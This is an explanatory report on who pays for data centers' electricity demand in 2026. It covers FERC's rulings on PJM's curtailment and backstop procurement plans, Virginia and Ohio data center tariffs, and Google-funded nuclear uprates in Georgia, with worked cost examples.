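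The quoted words closely follow the Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*. The Court upheld FERC's authority to set what wholesale markets pay customers for cutting their electricity use, even though the payments affect retail sales. But those customers took part voluntarily, and states could keep their own customers out of the program. PJM's cuts would have been compulsory for any data center that had not brought its own supply.

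PJM had tried to respect the boundary by proposing a plan in which it would have given its instructions to utilities, and states and utilities would have identified the data centers to cut. The plan was not entirely new, because PJM already orders utilities to disconnect customers in the worst emergencies. But utilities now choose whom to disconnect, and PJM wanted to decide that one class of customers would always be disconnected first.

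The concern about discrimination comes from another part of the same law, which forbids undue preference among similar customers. Under PJM's plan, a 60-megawatt data center that opened in May 2027 would have had normal service, while an identical one next door that opened in July would have been among the first to lose power, even though both would add the same amount to demand on a hot evening. PJM could reasonably reply that the second one arrived when the grid was already short, and that any new rule needs a starting date. FERC had not made a final finding of discrimination, but a better explanation of the starting date would not solve the problem of state authority.

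*Strike Two* (Marcellus Drilling News, 2026) reports that FERC kept two small pieces of the plan. One is probably PJM's proposed registry of large loads, because *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* (Breslin, 2026) reports a big change in how the grid tracks huge new users. The registry would record each site's size, location, starting date and backup generation. It could help PJM spot a developer who has asked four utilities to power the same project, and help states decide which customers should pay for what.

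The Hill described the result as leaving the issue largely to the states. A state could require new data centers in its territory to accept having their power cut first. That would help less with prices, because PJM's capacity price reflects demand across the region. If Maryland adopted such a rule and Virginia did not, data centers in Virginia could still raise the price that Maryland households pay.

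The ruling came two months before PJM's December auction, so the demand forecast for 2029/30 still includes new data centers without their own supply. Consumer advocates asked for a delay for this reason.

### How the backstop procurement was supposed to work

PJM's second plan was an extra purchase of new supply, which it calls a reliability backstop procurement. In a July 27 letter, the board set the initial target equal to the shortfall from the capacity auction, according to PJM (2026). PJM filed the plan with FERC four days later. The table shows the main terms, drawn from PJM's documents and the American Public Power Association.

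| Term | July 2026 plan |
|---|---|
| Amount | 6,831 MW, minus new supply that large customers arranged for themselves |
| Who could sell | Owners of new resources |
| Length of commitment | Up to 15 years |
| Highest price | $555 per megawatt-day |
| How PJM would rank offers | By how soon the supply would be ready and its average cost over the contract |
| Who would pay | Utilities and other electricity suppliers, according to forecast growth in their areas |

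The $555 ceiling is far above the $325 that plants received in the July auction, and almost exactly the price that PJM's simulation produced for that auction without a cap. The best argument for the backstop is that only new plants would receive the higher price. Buying all 6,831 megawatts at the ceiling would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Removing the auction's price cap would have cost nearly ten times as much, because most of the money would have gone to existing plants, and it would have added only 77 megawatts, at least in the short run.

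Owners of existing plants have reason to dislike a special purchase of new capacity. If PJM pays extra for new plants whenever it runs short of capacity, it holds down the price that other suppliers receive, and developers may wait for the next special purchase instead of building for the ordinary market.

The two plans were linked because, according to Data Center Frontier, a data center could also have obtained normal service if the backstop covered its capacity needs. If other customers paid for the backstop, they would be paying to protect the data center from having its power cut first.

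Google's contracts could have reduced the purchase, because PJM planned to subtract new supply that a large customer had arranged and to lower the share owed by that customer's area. If all of Google's uprates had qualified, they would have cut the target by about 850 megawatts, saving other buyers up to about $170 million a year at the ceiling price.

### Who pays if the data centers don't appear

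PJM would run the purchase, but the companies that supply electricity to customers would pay for it. PJM planned to divide the cost among areas based on how much demand it expected large loads to add between the summers of 2026 and 2028, and to keep each area's share fixed for all 15 years (PJM, 2026). Utilities that meet their capacity needs outside the auction would not take part.

Charging by growth is fairer than the ordinary auction in one respect, because it sends most of the bill to places such as northern Virginia, where developers are building data centers. But it relies on a forecast, and PJM cannot decide which customers within each area pay.

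In a hypothetical area, existing customers use 5,000 megawatts at the peak, and PJM expects data centers to add 1,000. That is a tenth of the growth in the whole region, so the area owes a tenth of the $1.4 billion, or about $138 million a year. The table shows the yearly cost to a household that uses 3 kilowatts at the peak.

| Data centers that open | If the state charges each one for its planned share | If everyone in the area shares the cost |
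|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 MW | $0 | $69 |
| 500 MW | $41 | $75 |
| None | $83 | $83 |

If the data centers open, households would pay either nothing or $69 a year, depending on the state's decision. If none open, each household would owe $83 a year for up to 15 years regardless of that decision, because there would be nobody else to charge for power plants the area did not need. The plants would still be useful to the region and help lower capacity prices, but households in other areas would get much of that benefit without paying for it.

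A state or utility could prevent this by making developers post a deposit or sign a long contract before the forecast includes them. PJM told FERC that the plan's success depended on states protecting their retail customers from cost shifts, Howland reported. PJM also acknowledged that it has no authority to charge individual data centers and that "state action will be essential," according to the American Public Power Association.

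### FERC's objections and the smaller purchase

PJM planned to accept offers from September 30 to October 21 and finish choosing among them by December 2, according to PJM (2026). It expected FERC's decision only one day before the first offers were due, according to a schedule from PJM (2026).

FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about cost allocation, and PJM postponed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*). The delay was frustrating for anyone worried about a shortage in 2028, but the allocation deserved more than two months of attention. A mistake could have affected bills until the 2040s, rather than for one year as in an ordinary auction.

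PJM then revised the plan. By early November, the consulting firm ICF had concluded that the new version reduces the risk for utilities, according to Howland. But it may not reduce the risk for households. If a power plant has a 15-year commitment and the expected data center never opens, somebody still has to pay the plant's owner or release the buyers from the commitment.

The amount at stake may also be much smaller than it was in July because utilities have lowered their forecasts. The table applies the original ceiling price to the July target and to Jefferies' low-end figure of 630 megawatts.

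| | 6,831 MW | 630 MW |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cost per year | $1.4 billion | $128 million |
| Highest cost over 15 years | $20.8 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Yearly cost to a 3 kW household, if spread evenly across PJM | $25 | $2 |

Before PJM proposed the backstop, utilities had little reason to keep their forecasts low. ComEd's request to PJM, for example, included 11,000 megawatts of additional large-load demand by 2040, 6,000 more than it had submitted a year earlier, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Under the backstop plan, a high forecast would have left the utility's area paying for 15 years. Some of the later reduction in forecasts surely reflects projects that developers delayed or dropped, but the possible charges also gave utilities a good reason to check their forecasts.

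The opposite risk is that utilities cut their forecasts too far to avoid the charge. PJM would then buy 630 megawatts and could be thousands of megawatts short when the data centers open. Because FERC rejected the plan to cut power to data centers first, they would have normal service and all customers would share the shortage.

### The June order to grid operators

FERC had opened a broader case on June 18, issuing an order to PJM (docket EL26-67) and similar orders to other regional grid operators. It was responding to the Secretary of Energy's October 2025 proposal to speed up the connection of large loads. The orders cover only regions with such an operator, and FERC left open the possibility of a rule for the rest of the country, according to the law firm White & Case.

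In PJM's case, FERC found that the existing rules appeared to be unjust and unreasonable because they did not address four subjects:

| Subject | What FERC thought might be missing |
|---|---|
| Applications and studies | A standard process for connecting large loads, and rules for how they operate afterward |
| Cost shifting | Public information on the cost of grid upgrades, and standard agreements for recovering it |
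| Flexible customers | Cheaper or faster service for large loads that agree to limit their use of the grid |
| Nearby power plants | Terms for generators that serve a large load close by |

The second subject, the standard cost recovery agreement, matters most to other ratepayers. Under such an agreement, the company taking transmission service for a data center would promise to pay toward the upgrades the data center needs. The utility would subtract those payments from what it collects through ordinary rates. If a $100 million upgrade costs $12 million in its first year and the company pays $9 million of that, other customers and the data center would share only the remaining $3 million through ordinary rates.

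FERC also said the case was not meant to disrupt existing commercial arrangements, and asked for enough time to finish agreements that are nearly complete. This is fair to developers who have already signed contracts. It also means some of the data centers now causing concern could connect under the old rules.

Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if grid operators did not address its concerns. He called this the agency's duty, not a threat (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

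FERC asked PJM to report how it would ensure adequate generation for large loads, but did not order it to obtain any particular amount of supply. PJM responded in July by describing the two plans, which FERC mostly blocked or sent back within three months. The plans came from 24 competing proposals by PJM, the market monitor and other groups, 13 for the backstop and 11 for service during shortages.

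The report also described slower changes. PJM is considering three ways to redesign its capacity market, and expects to file a proposal in 2027:

- Suppliers would have to cover the vast majority of their customers' demand with long-term commitments, or PJM would buy that capacity centrally.
- Different areas could choose different levels of reliability, and an area that bought less capacity would be cut first.
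- Power plants would earn more from energy and less from capacity.

The second option resembles the plan that FERC rejected, but applies to whole areas instead of individual customers. That might avoid some of the conflict with state authority, especially if states made the choice. It would be hard on households in an area whose data centers led it to choose to save money.

### What grid operators proposed in November

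PJM and its transmission owners, supported by Constellation and others, asked for more time to answer the June order. On August 14, FERC paused the case for 90 days, until November 16 (FERC (2026)). A company that filed its own proposal by then would not have to defend the old rules while FERC considered the new ones.

This arrangement gives utilities and grid operators such as PJM an important advantage, because by filing first they can put their preferred rules before FERC. When one of them proposes new rules under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, FERC must accept them if they are just and reasonable, even if it would have preferred something else. When FERC acts on its own under section 206, it must first show that the existing rules are unlawful, and it then chooses the replacement.

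The proposed cost terms come mainly from the utilities that own the transmission lines. They told FERC that they have the exclusive right to propose regional rates and cost allocation in PJM. They planned to file standard cost recovery agreements, charges for new kinds of service, and penalties for customers that exceed their limits. Consumer advocates will want to read the details carefully because the utilities, which know their networks best, also earn a return on new lines.

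Under its November proposal, PJM would study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). For example, if PJM separately studied a 500-megawatt data center and a 500-megawatt gas plant connecting near each other, it might find that each needs a stronger line to distant parts of the grid. Studying them together might show that most of the power would flow from the plant to the data center and that neither needs the line.

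Avoiding a new power line could save everyone money, because customers would not have to pay for it. But a faster review does not by itself require the data center to supply the gas plant. If PJM approves data centers sooner and the gas plants start operating late, the shortage will get worse.

Other grid operators put more emphasis on flexible demand, public information about costs, and rules for large loads to bring their own capacity. Those capacity rules will test how far FERC's October ruling reaches. FERC objected to how PJM would have treated retail customers that lacked new supply, and another operator might win approval for rules with a similar aim by placing the duty to bring capacity on utilities or other wholesale buyers.

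FERC usually has 60 days to act on a section 205 filing, so decisions on the November proposals could come in January 2027. A cost recovery agreement would answer part of the five states' objection to the June order, but it would not change the formula that assigns Maryland a share of the cost of lines built for data centers elsewhere.

### What the White House pledge can do

Without a federal requirement, much depends on what companies have promised. The best known promise is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which Google and other companies made at the White House in March. The American Public Power Association reported that it and some of its member utilities signed too. To support its plan to cut power to new data centers first, PJM cited the pledge's commitment to contribute "to electric and community resilience" and its aim of protecting Americans from higher prices.

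The pledge, made at the White House, is voluntary. FERC and state commissions cannot enforce it, because they enforce only laws, their own orders and the rates they have approved. The president cannot set electricity rates. A household whose bill went up would struggle to sue Google over the pledge, because it has no contract with Google and would have to show how much of the increase Google caused.

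A company like Google cannot keep the promise by volunteering to pay a higher capacity price than its neighbors, because PJM has to charge the rates in its approved tariff. Bowring, the head of PJM's market monitor, pointed to this obstacle. Google can instead add as much new capacity as its data centers need, at about the time they need it, but the uprates may do this only in part.

The pledge also puts companies that fund new capacity at a cost disadvantage to those that don't. Suppose two companies each build a 100-megawatt data center. One pays $20 million a year above market prices to bring new capacity, and the other relies on the existing grid. Both get the same service and pay the same capacity price, and the second company benefits from the supply the first one added. Google can afford the extra cost. A developer that rents space to other businesses on thin margins has more reason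 to rely on the existing grid, and it may not have signed the pledge.

PJM's rejected plan would have changed that calculation, because the second data center would have lost power first. For now, a promise becomes enforceable when a company puts it into a contract with a utility or when a state commission writes it into a rate. The contract can specify how much the company must pay, for how long, and what happens if it never builds the data center.

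## State electricity rates for data centers

Virginia and Ohio make large new data centers pay for most of the power they reserve, even if they never use it. Illinois, home to four of the six plants in Google's uprate deal, still had no such law in early December 2026. These rules can help utilities recover much of what they spend on local lines and, in Virginia, on power plants, but they don't control the price of capacity in PJM.

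### How a commission sets rates

A commission starts with the total a utility may collect, which covers its running costs, depreciation and taxes, plus a return on its investments. It then divides that total among customer classes, such as households, small businesses and large industrial users. Finally, it sets the charges within each class. For large users, these include a demand charge based on the most power they draw at one time.

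Dominion asked for $822 million more in 2026 and another $345 million in 2027. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) allowed $565.7 million and $209.9 million. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month pays $11.24 more a month in 2026 and another $2.36 in 2027. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Approve New Dominion Rates, Assign More Costs to Data Centers* puts the 2026 increase at $16, probably because it includes fuel.

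The commissioners also created a separate class, GS-5, for Dominion's largest steady users. For example, a utility might earn 6% on $1 billion invested to serve data centers and 20% on $1 billion invested to serve factories. If both groups are in one class, the commission sees a 13% return and has no reason to look further. If they are in separate classes, it can see that the factories are covering some of the data centers' costs.

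Dominion had earned a 6.28% return on serving the customers who will make up the new GS-5 rate class, and 20.75% on the others in their old class. For transmission alone, the returns were 3.01% and 22.41%. Dominion earned a lower return only on outdoor lighting, so households were paying more than data centers relative to what they cost to serve. This seems to conflict with the state auditors' conclusion in December 2024 that data centers paid the full cost of their service, although the auditors had to rely on earlier data.

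### How Virginia divides the cost of power plants

A separate rate class makes it possible to see when costs are divided unevenly, but the commission still has to change the division. For now, Dominion is keeping its "average and excess" method, which divides part of the cost of power plants among classes by their average use, and the rest by how far each class's peak use exceeds its average.

If households used 500 megawatts on average and 1,000 at the July peak, while data centers used a steady 500, the data centers would pay a third of the cost of the plants under Dominion's method. If the commission instead used the peaks in six different months, and households averaged 800 megawatts at those peaks, the data centers would pay 500/1,300 of the cost, or 38%. For plants that cost $1 billion a year, the change would move about $51 million a year from households to data centers.

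The commissioners told Dominion to present three alternative methods for dividing plant costs at its 2027 review, including one based on six or more monthly peaks in demand. The advocacy group Clean Virginia objected to the wait in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). The Southern Environmental Law Center was more positive in *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025), citing the "much stronger financial requirements" for the new rate class. Both groups have a point, because the new terms protect households if a data center's plans fail, but the method for dividing plant costs affects household bills even if every data center opens on time.

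### Minimum demand charges

A minimum demand charge makes a data center pay for at least a set share of the power it reserved. Suppose a data center reserves 100 megawatts but uses only 40, and the utility spends $100 million on lines and transformers to serve it. That spending adds about $12 million a year to the utility's costs, or $120,000 for each reserved megawatt. The last column is based on 500,000 households covering whatever the data center doesn't pay.

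| Minimum | Megawatts billed | Data center pays per year | Others pay per year | Each household pays per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $4.8 million | $7.2 million | $14.40 |
| 65% | 65 | $7.8 million | $4.2 million | $8.40 |
| 82.5% | 82.5 | $9.9 million | $2.1 million | $4.20 |
| 85% | 85 | $10.2 million | $1.8 million | $3.60 |

With an 85% minimum, the data center pays a demand charge on more than twice the power it uses, and other customers still owe $1.8 million a year. The minimum applies only to the demand charge, so the data center pays for energy only by the megawatt-hours it uses.

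AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, used to have a 65% minimum, according to the law firm Vorys. Its newer data center tariff, or published set of rates and terms, sets the minimum at 15 of the first 25 megawatts, 85% of the next 50, and everything above 75, capped at 85% of the total. That comes to 82.5 megawatts for the 100-megawatt data center in the example, and the cap applies from about 117 megawatts. If 85% of the data center's highest use in the past 11 months is greater, that becomes the minimum.

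Dominion charges an 85% minimum for transmission and local distribution, but only 60% for generation. If the power plants needed for the 100 megawatts cost $25 million a year, the minimum charge covers $15 million and leaves $10 million unpaid, a much larger gap than for transmission and distribution. One argument for the lower percentage is that Dominion can sell unused electricity in PJM's market, while unused substation capacity has no buyers.

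New data centers in Virginia owe the generation minimum even if they buy their electricity from another supplier. If Google or Amazon bought electricity from Constellation for a new data center there, the company would still have to pay Dominion for 60% of the generation it reserved. The commissioners reasoned that Dominion has to plan power plants years ahead for customers who can return to it later.

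The commissioners were less strict about two older rate options, which let some large users pay PJM's market price for generation instead of the usual rate. Dominion owns less generation than its customers need and buys the rest, so the options don't harm households as long as those users take no more than Dominion buys. If they take more and market prices are low, households have to cover more of the cost of Dominion's own plants. The commissioners told Dominion to keep these users' consumption within the amount it buys, but set no formal cap.

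### Contracts, collateral and exit fees

A minimum charge does little if a data center can close after two years and stop paying, so both states added terms that hold it to its agreement. The Ohio terms come from the state commission's order of July 9, 2025, which Walmart (2025) later filed as an exhibit in a Florida rate case.

| | Dominion, Virginia | AEP Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Any user of 25 MW or more at one site whose average use is at least 75% of its peak | New data centers above 25 MW, and existing ones that grow by more than 25 MW |
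| Start | January 1, 2027 | 2025, for contracts signed after the tariff took effect |
| Contract | 14 years, including up to 4 years to build up demand | Up to 4 years to build up demand, then 8 years |
| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, reduced by up to 70% for strong credit | Half of the contract's minimum charges, unless the customer has strong credit |
| Cost of leaving early | All the minimum charges left in the contract | Three years of minimum charges, and only after the fifth year at full demand |
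| Reducing the reservation | 20% free, and another 30% if a different customer takes it over | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it over |

Virginia's contract and collateral terms apply only to customers who first take service and sign in 2027 or later. Data centers that Dominion served before 2016 don't owe the minimum charges.

The contracts are long for a technology company, but they end well before a power line is paid off. If customers pay off $100 million of equipment evenly over 40 years, $65 million remains when a 14-year contract ends. In Virginia, a data center that stays after its contract ends must keep paying the minimum charge. If a data center leaves, other customers pay the remaining cost unless someone else needs the equipment.

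A central dispute in Ohio was how much of that debt the contracts should cover. A witness for the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, calculated that 6,407 megawatts of new data centers with a 60% minimum would pay about $2.1 billion over eight years, in today's money, well above the $1.2 billion he estimated a new high-voltage line would cost over 40 years. AEP Ohio replied that it might need three lines. At the same price, those would cost $3.6 billion. Even an 85% minimum would bring in only about $3 billion, some of which also has to pay for the existing grid. The witness's calculation is sound for one line, but AEP Ohio had good reason to want more protection.

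Collateral protects the utility if a customer can't pay. In Virginia, the 100-megawatt data center would post $150 million, or as little as $45 million with excellent credit, and get back a fourteenth of it each year. Under the rates in the example, its minimum charges over 14 years would total about $353 million if it reached full demand immediately. The collateral would cover 43% of that, or 13% with the full discount. The discount makes sense for Google and Amazon, which are unlikely to default, but it would be riskier for a developer whose only asset is the data center. In Ohio, a customer's financial sponsor can post the collateral instead if it also signs the contract, Utility Dive reported.

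Ohio's exit fee would be $29.7 million in the example. A data center can use this option only after the fifth of eight years at full demand, so the fee roughly equals what it would owe if it stayed. AEP Ohio must then propose a way to return the money to its customers within six months. Virginia has not yet decided what Dominion should do with exit fees.

Virginia weakens its minimum by letting a data center reduce its reservation by 20% without a fee if it gives three years' notice. If the data center cut its reservation from 100 megawatts to 80, its 85% minimum would fall from 85 megawatts to 68, and the yearly cost to others would rise from $1.8 million to $3.8 million.

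### Paying for equipment up front

A data center can also pay upfront for the equipment a utility builds to serve it, which utilities call a contribution in aid of construction. If the data center pays the full $30 million cost of a substation, other customers owe nothing for building it, even if the data center soon closes.

On July 31, 2026, Virginia's commission gave Dominion 90 days to propose such a payment for new and expanding large users. According to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*, it would apply to substations and lines that Dominion builds only to connect a particular user. This is close to what Jacobs of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants FERC to require.

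The order does not settle who pays for larger lines farther from the data center. Their cost is harder to assign because several data centers, and sometimes ordinary growth, can contribute to the need for one. Utility Dive reported that the commission may consider in a new case whether to charge the GS-5 class directly for these lines. The commission wants an "acceptable and symmetrical approach", according to News From The States, and wants large users to pay a "fair and reasonable — but not excessive" share, according to E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*.

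If a developer cancels or delays its project by more than a year before the planned connection date, it must repay AEP Ohio everything the utility spent building for it. That obligation ends when the project is complete, and the minimum charges then apply.

### The dispute in Ohio and what followed

AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 because it feared it could not serve them reliably. More than 50 customers had asked for over 30,000 megawatts, while the utility's highest demand that year was 9,388 megawatts.

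AEP Ohio proposed the data center tariff in May 2024, and the parties to the case signed two competing settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Constellation signed one, along with several business groups. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and Walmart signed the other. The technology companies' version applied to every industry, started at 50 megawatts, and allowed some customers to leave without a fee after seven years. It also reduced the billing minimums, according to News From The States.

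The technology companies' best objection was that charging a 100-megawatt data center under different terms from a 100-megawatt factory is discrimination, because the two use the grid in much the same way. AEP's utilities in Indiana and West Virginia had agreed to terms that covered all large users. A company affiliated with Meta added that AEP Ohio had produced only a one-page summary of its grid studies.

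The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) sided with AEP Ohio. Data centers accounted for 4,000 of the 4,400 megawatts of new demand already under contract in central Ohio, where all power has to arrive over long-distance lines. The commissioners also agreed that a data center that forecasts its needs accurately would pay the same rates as before. The commission's chair, Jenifer French, called the result a "well-balanced package" (PUCO, 2025).

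That reasoning is convincing for central Ohio in 2025, where one industry was causing nearly all the growth in electricity demand. Virginia's approach is more robust because it applies to any user with the same size and pattern of demand.

After the tariff took effect, AEP Ohio said requests had fallen from more than 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. Developers had to control a site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a study within 45 days or lose their place in line. Those fees are small for a real project, so the prospect of paying for unused power for 12 years probably did more to discourage speculators. Some developers may have moved their requests to another utility, which would ease demand around Columbus but not across the PJM grid.

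*AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending* (Howland, 2026) reports that large users kept signing up for power, bringing AEP's contracts with them across all its states to 84,000 megawatts by October 2026, partly because of a 10,400-megawatt data center in Ohio. That project alone is larger than AEP Ohio's peak demand in 2023. Critics in Canary Media's *Questionable data center forecasts are driving up Ohio power bills* doubt the state's forecasts, which rely on ambitious data center plans.

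Ohio has since added two more protections, including a minimum monthly customer charge for new data centers. The commission approved the charge in April 2026, in a case that also let AEP Ohio collect $11 million more for local distribution, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). The utility had asked for $97 million.

AEP Ohio provides default service, the electricity it buys for customers who don't choose a supplier. In August the commission required the utility to buy this electricity separately for data centers and charge them the whole cost, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026). Constellation had argued for something similar in the earlier case. If a huge data center can join default service whenever market prices rise, suppliers charge everyone more to cover the risk.

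### The states where the reactors stand

A state's data center rates apply to data centers that connect to the grid in that state, wherever the reactors they contract with are located. A Maryland rule would therefore not apply to an Amazon data center in Virginia that relies on Maryland's Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant.

Illinois's proposed POWER Act covers data centers' water and energy use and their effect on utility bills. Lawmakers failed to advance it in the spring, according to WGLT's *Lawmakers, stakeholders are ready for summer of data center negotiations* (2026). Talamonti (2026) reported in *House leader ‘hoping’ to pass data center bill in January* that Governor JB Pritzker expected a bill in time for the fall session, but the House majority leader thought January was more likely.

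The majority leader was right about the fall session, when talks on the Illinois POWER Act broke down, according to *Data center inaction* (Doughterty, 2026). One of the act's sponsors is also sponsoring a narrower bill, which environmental groups call "skinny". *Negotiations Over Illinois Data Center Regulations Stall* (Gopal, 2026) describes the January session as the last chance to pass the POWER Act.

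Maryland's Next Generation Energy Act of 2025 requires utilities to propose separate rates for very large, steady users and to protect households from the financial risk. As passed, the requirement starts at 100 megawatts, so a 90-megawatt data center that would face the new terms in Virginia or Ohio could avoid similar terms in Maryland.

Pennsylvania's utility commission proposed a model tariff in November 2025. The model is guidance, and it protects a utility's customers only if the utility files its own version and the commission approves it. In New Jersey, legislators took up a bill in 2025 requiring the state's utility regulator to study a separate rate for large data centers. Existing rates would stay in place until the regulator acted on the study.

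AlSammarraie's article, as reposted by nuclear-news, mentions polls that show growing dissatisfaction with data centers, with electricity bills among the main concerns, but it gives no figures. That dissatisfaction gives politicians a reason to keep up the pressure on the industry, and E&E News reports that members of both parties intend to do so.

### Why these rates don't lower the capacity price

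By the market monitor's estimate, data centers add about $135 to the 3-kilowatt household's capacity costs in 2028/29. Minimum charges and exit fees in Virginia and Ohio do not reduce that amount. A data center in Ohio can pay for every line and substation that AEP Ohio builds for it and still add 100 megawatts to the demand for which PJM buys capacity.

FERC's October ruling left retail service to the states, so a state could try to make up for the higher capacity price by charging its data centers extra and crediting the money to households. But a state such as Ohio can charge only the data centers within its borders. If it acted alone, developers would have a reason to build in a neighboring state, where they would raise the same capacity price without paying the charge.

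State rates can help indirectly by improving demand forecasts. AEP Ohio adds a new data center to the forecast it sends PJM only after the customer has signed a contract, so a developer has to commit money before its project affects the capacity auction. If every utility in PJM did the same, PJM would buy less capacity for data centers that never open, though the capacity price might stay at the cap for now.

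### If the data centers close before the contracts end

AlSammarraie points out that the chips companies are installing this year could become outdated long before their 20-year power contracts expire. That is almost certain, since technology companies usually expect servers to last about five or six years. A 20-year contract would cover three or four generations of servers.

When chips become outdated, a data center's owner can install new ones in the same building and keep using its power line. If the new chips need half the electricity for the same work, the owner can run twice as many. The risk to other ratepayers is that demand for computing falls or moves elsewhere, leaving the building empty.

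Suppose the 100-megawatt data center opens in Virginia in January 2028 and closes ten years later. It still owes four years of minimum charges, about $41 million for wires and $60 million for power plants. If it goes bankrupt, Dominion can draw on about $43 million of collateral, or $13 million if the company once had excellent credit. From 2042, when the contract would have ended, other customers pay any remaining cost of the equipment. The table shows how much the state rates would recover of each stranded cost, meaning the cost of equipment or supply that the data center no longer needs.

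| Stranded cost | Recovered under the Virginia and Ohio rates |
|---|---|
| Substation for one data center | All of it in Virginia, if the customer pays up front under the new policy |
| Wider local grid upgrades | Up to 85% of the yearly cost until the contract ends |
| Dominion's power plants | 60% of the yearly cost until the contract ends, plus any income from selling the unused power |
| Regional lines that PJM charges to other states | Nothing for customers in those states |
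| Capacity PJM bought for the data center | Nothing through Virginia's minimum charge, which leaves it out |

Google and Amazon would still owe Constellation for their nuclear power, and the reactors would supply a grid with less demand. Households might then pay less for capacity and energy but more for power lines.

Some of the money that the state rates recover may also not reach the people who paid for the unused lines. Rural cooperatives and city utilities in Ohio share AEP's transmission system and pay for it through rates that FERC regulates. According to the order in Walmart's filing, two groups that supply them, Buckeye Power and American Municipal Power, told the Ohio commission that nothing in the tariff would pass the money from data centers' minimum charges and exit fees on to their customers. AEP Ohio answered that this was a matter for FERC.

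## Nuclear power sold through regulated utilities

Georgia Power owns power plants, runs local wires and bills customers. On September 21, 2026, it asked Georgia regulators to approve a deal in which Google would help pay for upgrades at four reactors. Unlike Constellation, which signed its contracts with Google two weeks later, Georgia Power has an ordinary retail rate to which it can add a cost overrun.

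### How a regulated utility recovers its investment

When a utility builds something, it recovers the cost from customers over many years and earns a return on the unpaid balance. Suppose it spends $100 million on a reactor, recovers the money evenly over 20 years and earns 8% a year. The last column assumes that the work runs 25% over budget and the state commission lets the utility recover the entire overrun.

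| | On budget | 25% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | $100 million | $125 million |
| Repayment in the first year | $5 million | $6.25 million |
| Return in the first year | $8 million | $10 million |
| Customers pay in the first year | $13 million | $16.25 million |
| Customers pay over 20 years | $184 million | $230 million |

A commission can refuse to pass on to customers any spending it finds imprudent, meaning spending that a sensible manager would not have approved at the time, and shareholders then bear the loss. But a nuclear project can run far over budget without anyone being careless. If the commission allows the extra $25 million, shareholders collect $21 million more in returns than if the work had gone to plan.

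In exchange for taking this risk, customers pay what the reactor costs, even if electricity becomes expensive elsewhere. Georgia also has no capacity auction, so a new data center doesn't raise what customers pay for every old plant. In the invented PJM example earlier, 1% more demand raised the cost of capacity by 35%. If a regulated utility met 1% more demand with plants that cost twice as much as its old ones, its total cost would rise by about 2%.

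### What the Vogtle expansion did to bills

Georgia Power's customers recently experienced a nuclear overrun. The company finished the two newest reactors at its Vogtle plant years late and billions of dollars over budget, according to Axios' *Plant Vogtle nuclear reactor starts commercial operations* (2024).

Customers began paying a surcharge for the cost of financing construction before the reactors produced any power. Georgia Power's *Nuclear Construction Cost Recovery Schedule* (2023) set it at 4.3673% of the base bill from March 2023, or $4.37 on a base bill of $100. The surcharge was due to end once the last reactor was running, when more of the construction cost would be added to rates. Georgia Power (2023) estimated that a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would then pay $8.95 a month more, even with the surcharge gone. Under the settlement behind this increase, customers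 took on another $7.56 billion of construction costs, according to WABE's *Georgia Power customers could see monthly bills rise another $9*.

Shareholders paid for some of the overrun. The commission cut Georgia Power's allowed profit during construction, and the company agreed to absorb $694 million of capital costs, according to AlbanyCEO's *PSC’s Public Interest Advocacy Staff & Georgia Power Reach Agreement* (2023). That $694 million is less than a tenth of what the settlement added to customers' bills.

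### What Google would pay for in Georgia

The new deal covers Vogtle's two older reactors and both reactors at the Hatch plant. World Nuclear News' *Google agreement to support Georgia plant uprates* (2026) reports that the uprates would add about 96 megawatts to Georgia Power's share of the plants. Cooperatives and cities own the rest, and their customers will presumably pay for their part of the work without Google's help.

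Google would subscribe to a new rate called NU-1 and pay a premium for the added output. In return, it would receive zero emission credits, which let it count the power as carbon-free. Illinois utilities bought credits of the same name with their customers' money, but in Georgia Google would be the buyer. The electricity would go to the grid, and a Georgia Power spokesman said the agreement wasn't tied to any specific data center, according to 95.5 WSB's *Georgia Power, Google propose partnership to upgrade Georgia nuclear plants* (2026).

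Georgia Power would still do the work and raise the money. It would probably add the uprates to the investments on which customers pay a return, then use Google's fee to reduce what other customers owe. *Georgia Power nuclear reactors to get huge face-lift, paid partly by Google* (Swartz, 2026) reports that federal and state tax credits and a pending federal loan guarantee would offset some of the cost.

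Google's money matters most at Hatch. The commission approved the Vogtle uprates in July 2025, before Google was involved, so customers were already due to pay for them and any fee from Google would save them money. At Hatch, according to Power Magazine, the commission allowed only preliminary planning, licensing and engineering. Its staff had advised delaying the Hatch upgrades, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *PSC, others question Georgia Power’s forecast amid historic expansion* (2025). If Google's fee persuades the commission to approve Hatch now, customers will take on a construction risk that they would otherwise have avoided, at least for a while.

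As in PJM, the new output is years away. Southern Nuclear, which operates the reactors, expects to apply for the federal license changes for Hatch in the second quarter of 2027 and for Vogtle in the last quarter of 2028, according to a schedule its regulatory affairs director, Jamie Coleman, sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NEI Magazine reported that Georgia Power's 2025 plan scheduled the uprates for between 2028 and 2034.

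### The $900 million in benefits

Georgia Power (2026) projects that the agreement will bring customers about $900 million in benefits. The total covers the remaining lives of the reactors, according to AM 1180 Radio's *Georgia Power Says Google Agreement Could Provide $900 Million In Customer Benefits*. Nobody outside the case can reproduce the estimate because Georgia Power redacted the entire subscription agreement, including what Google would pay.

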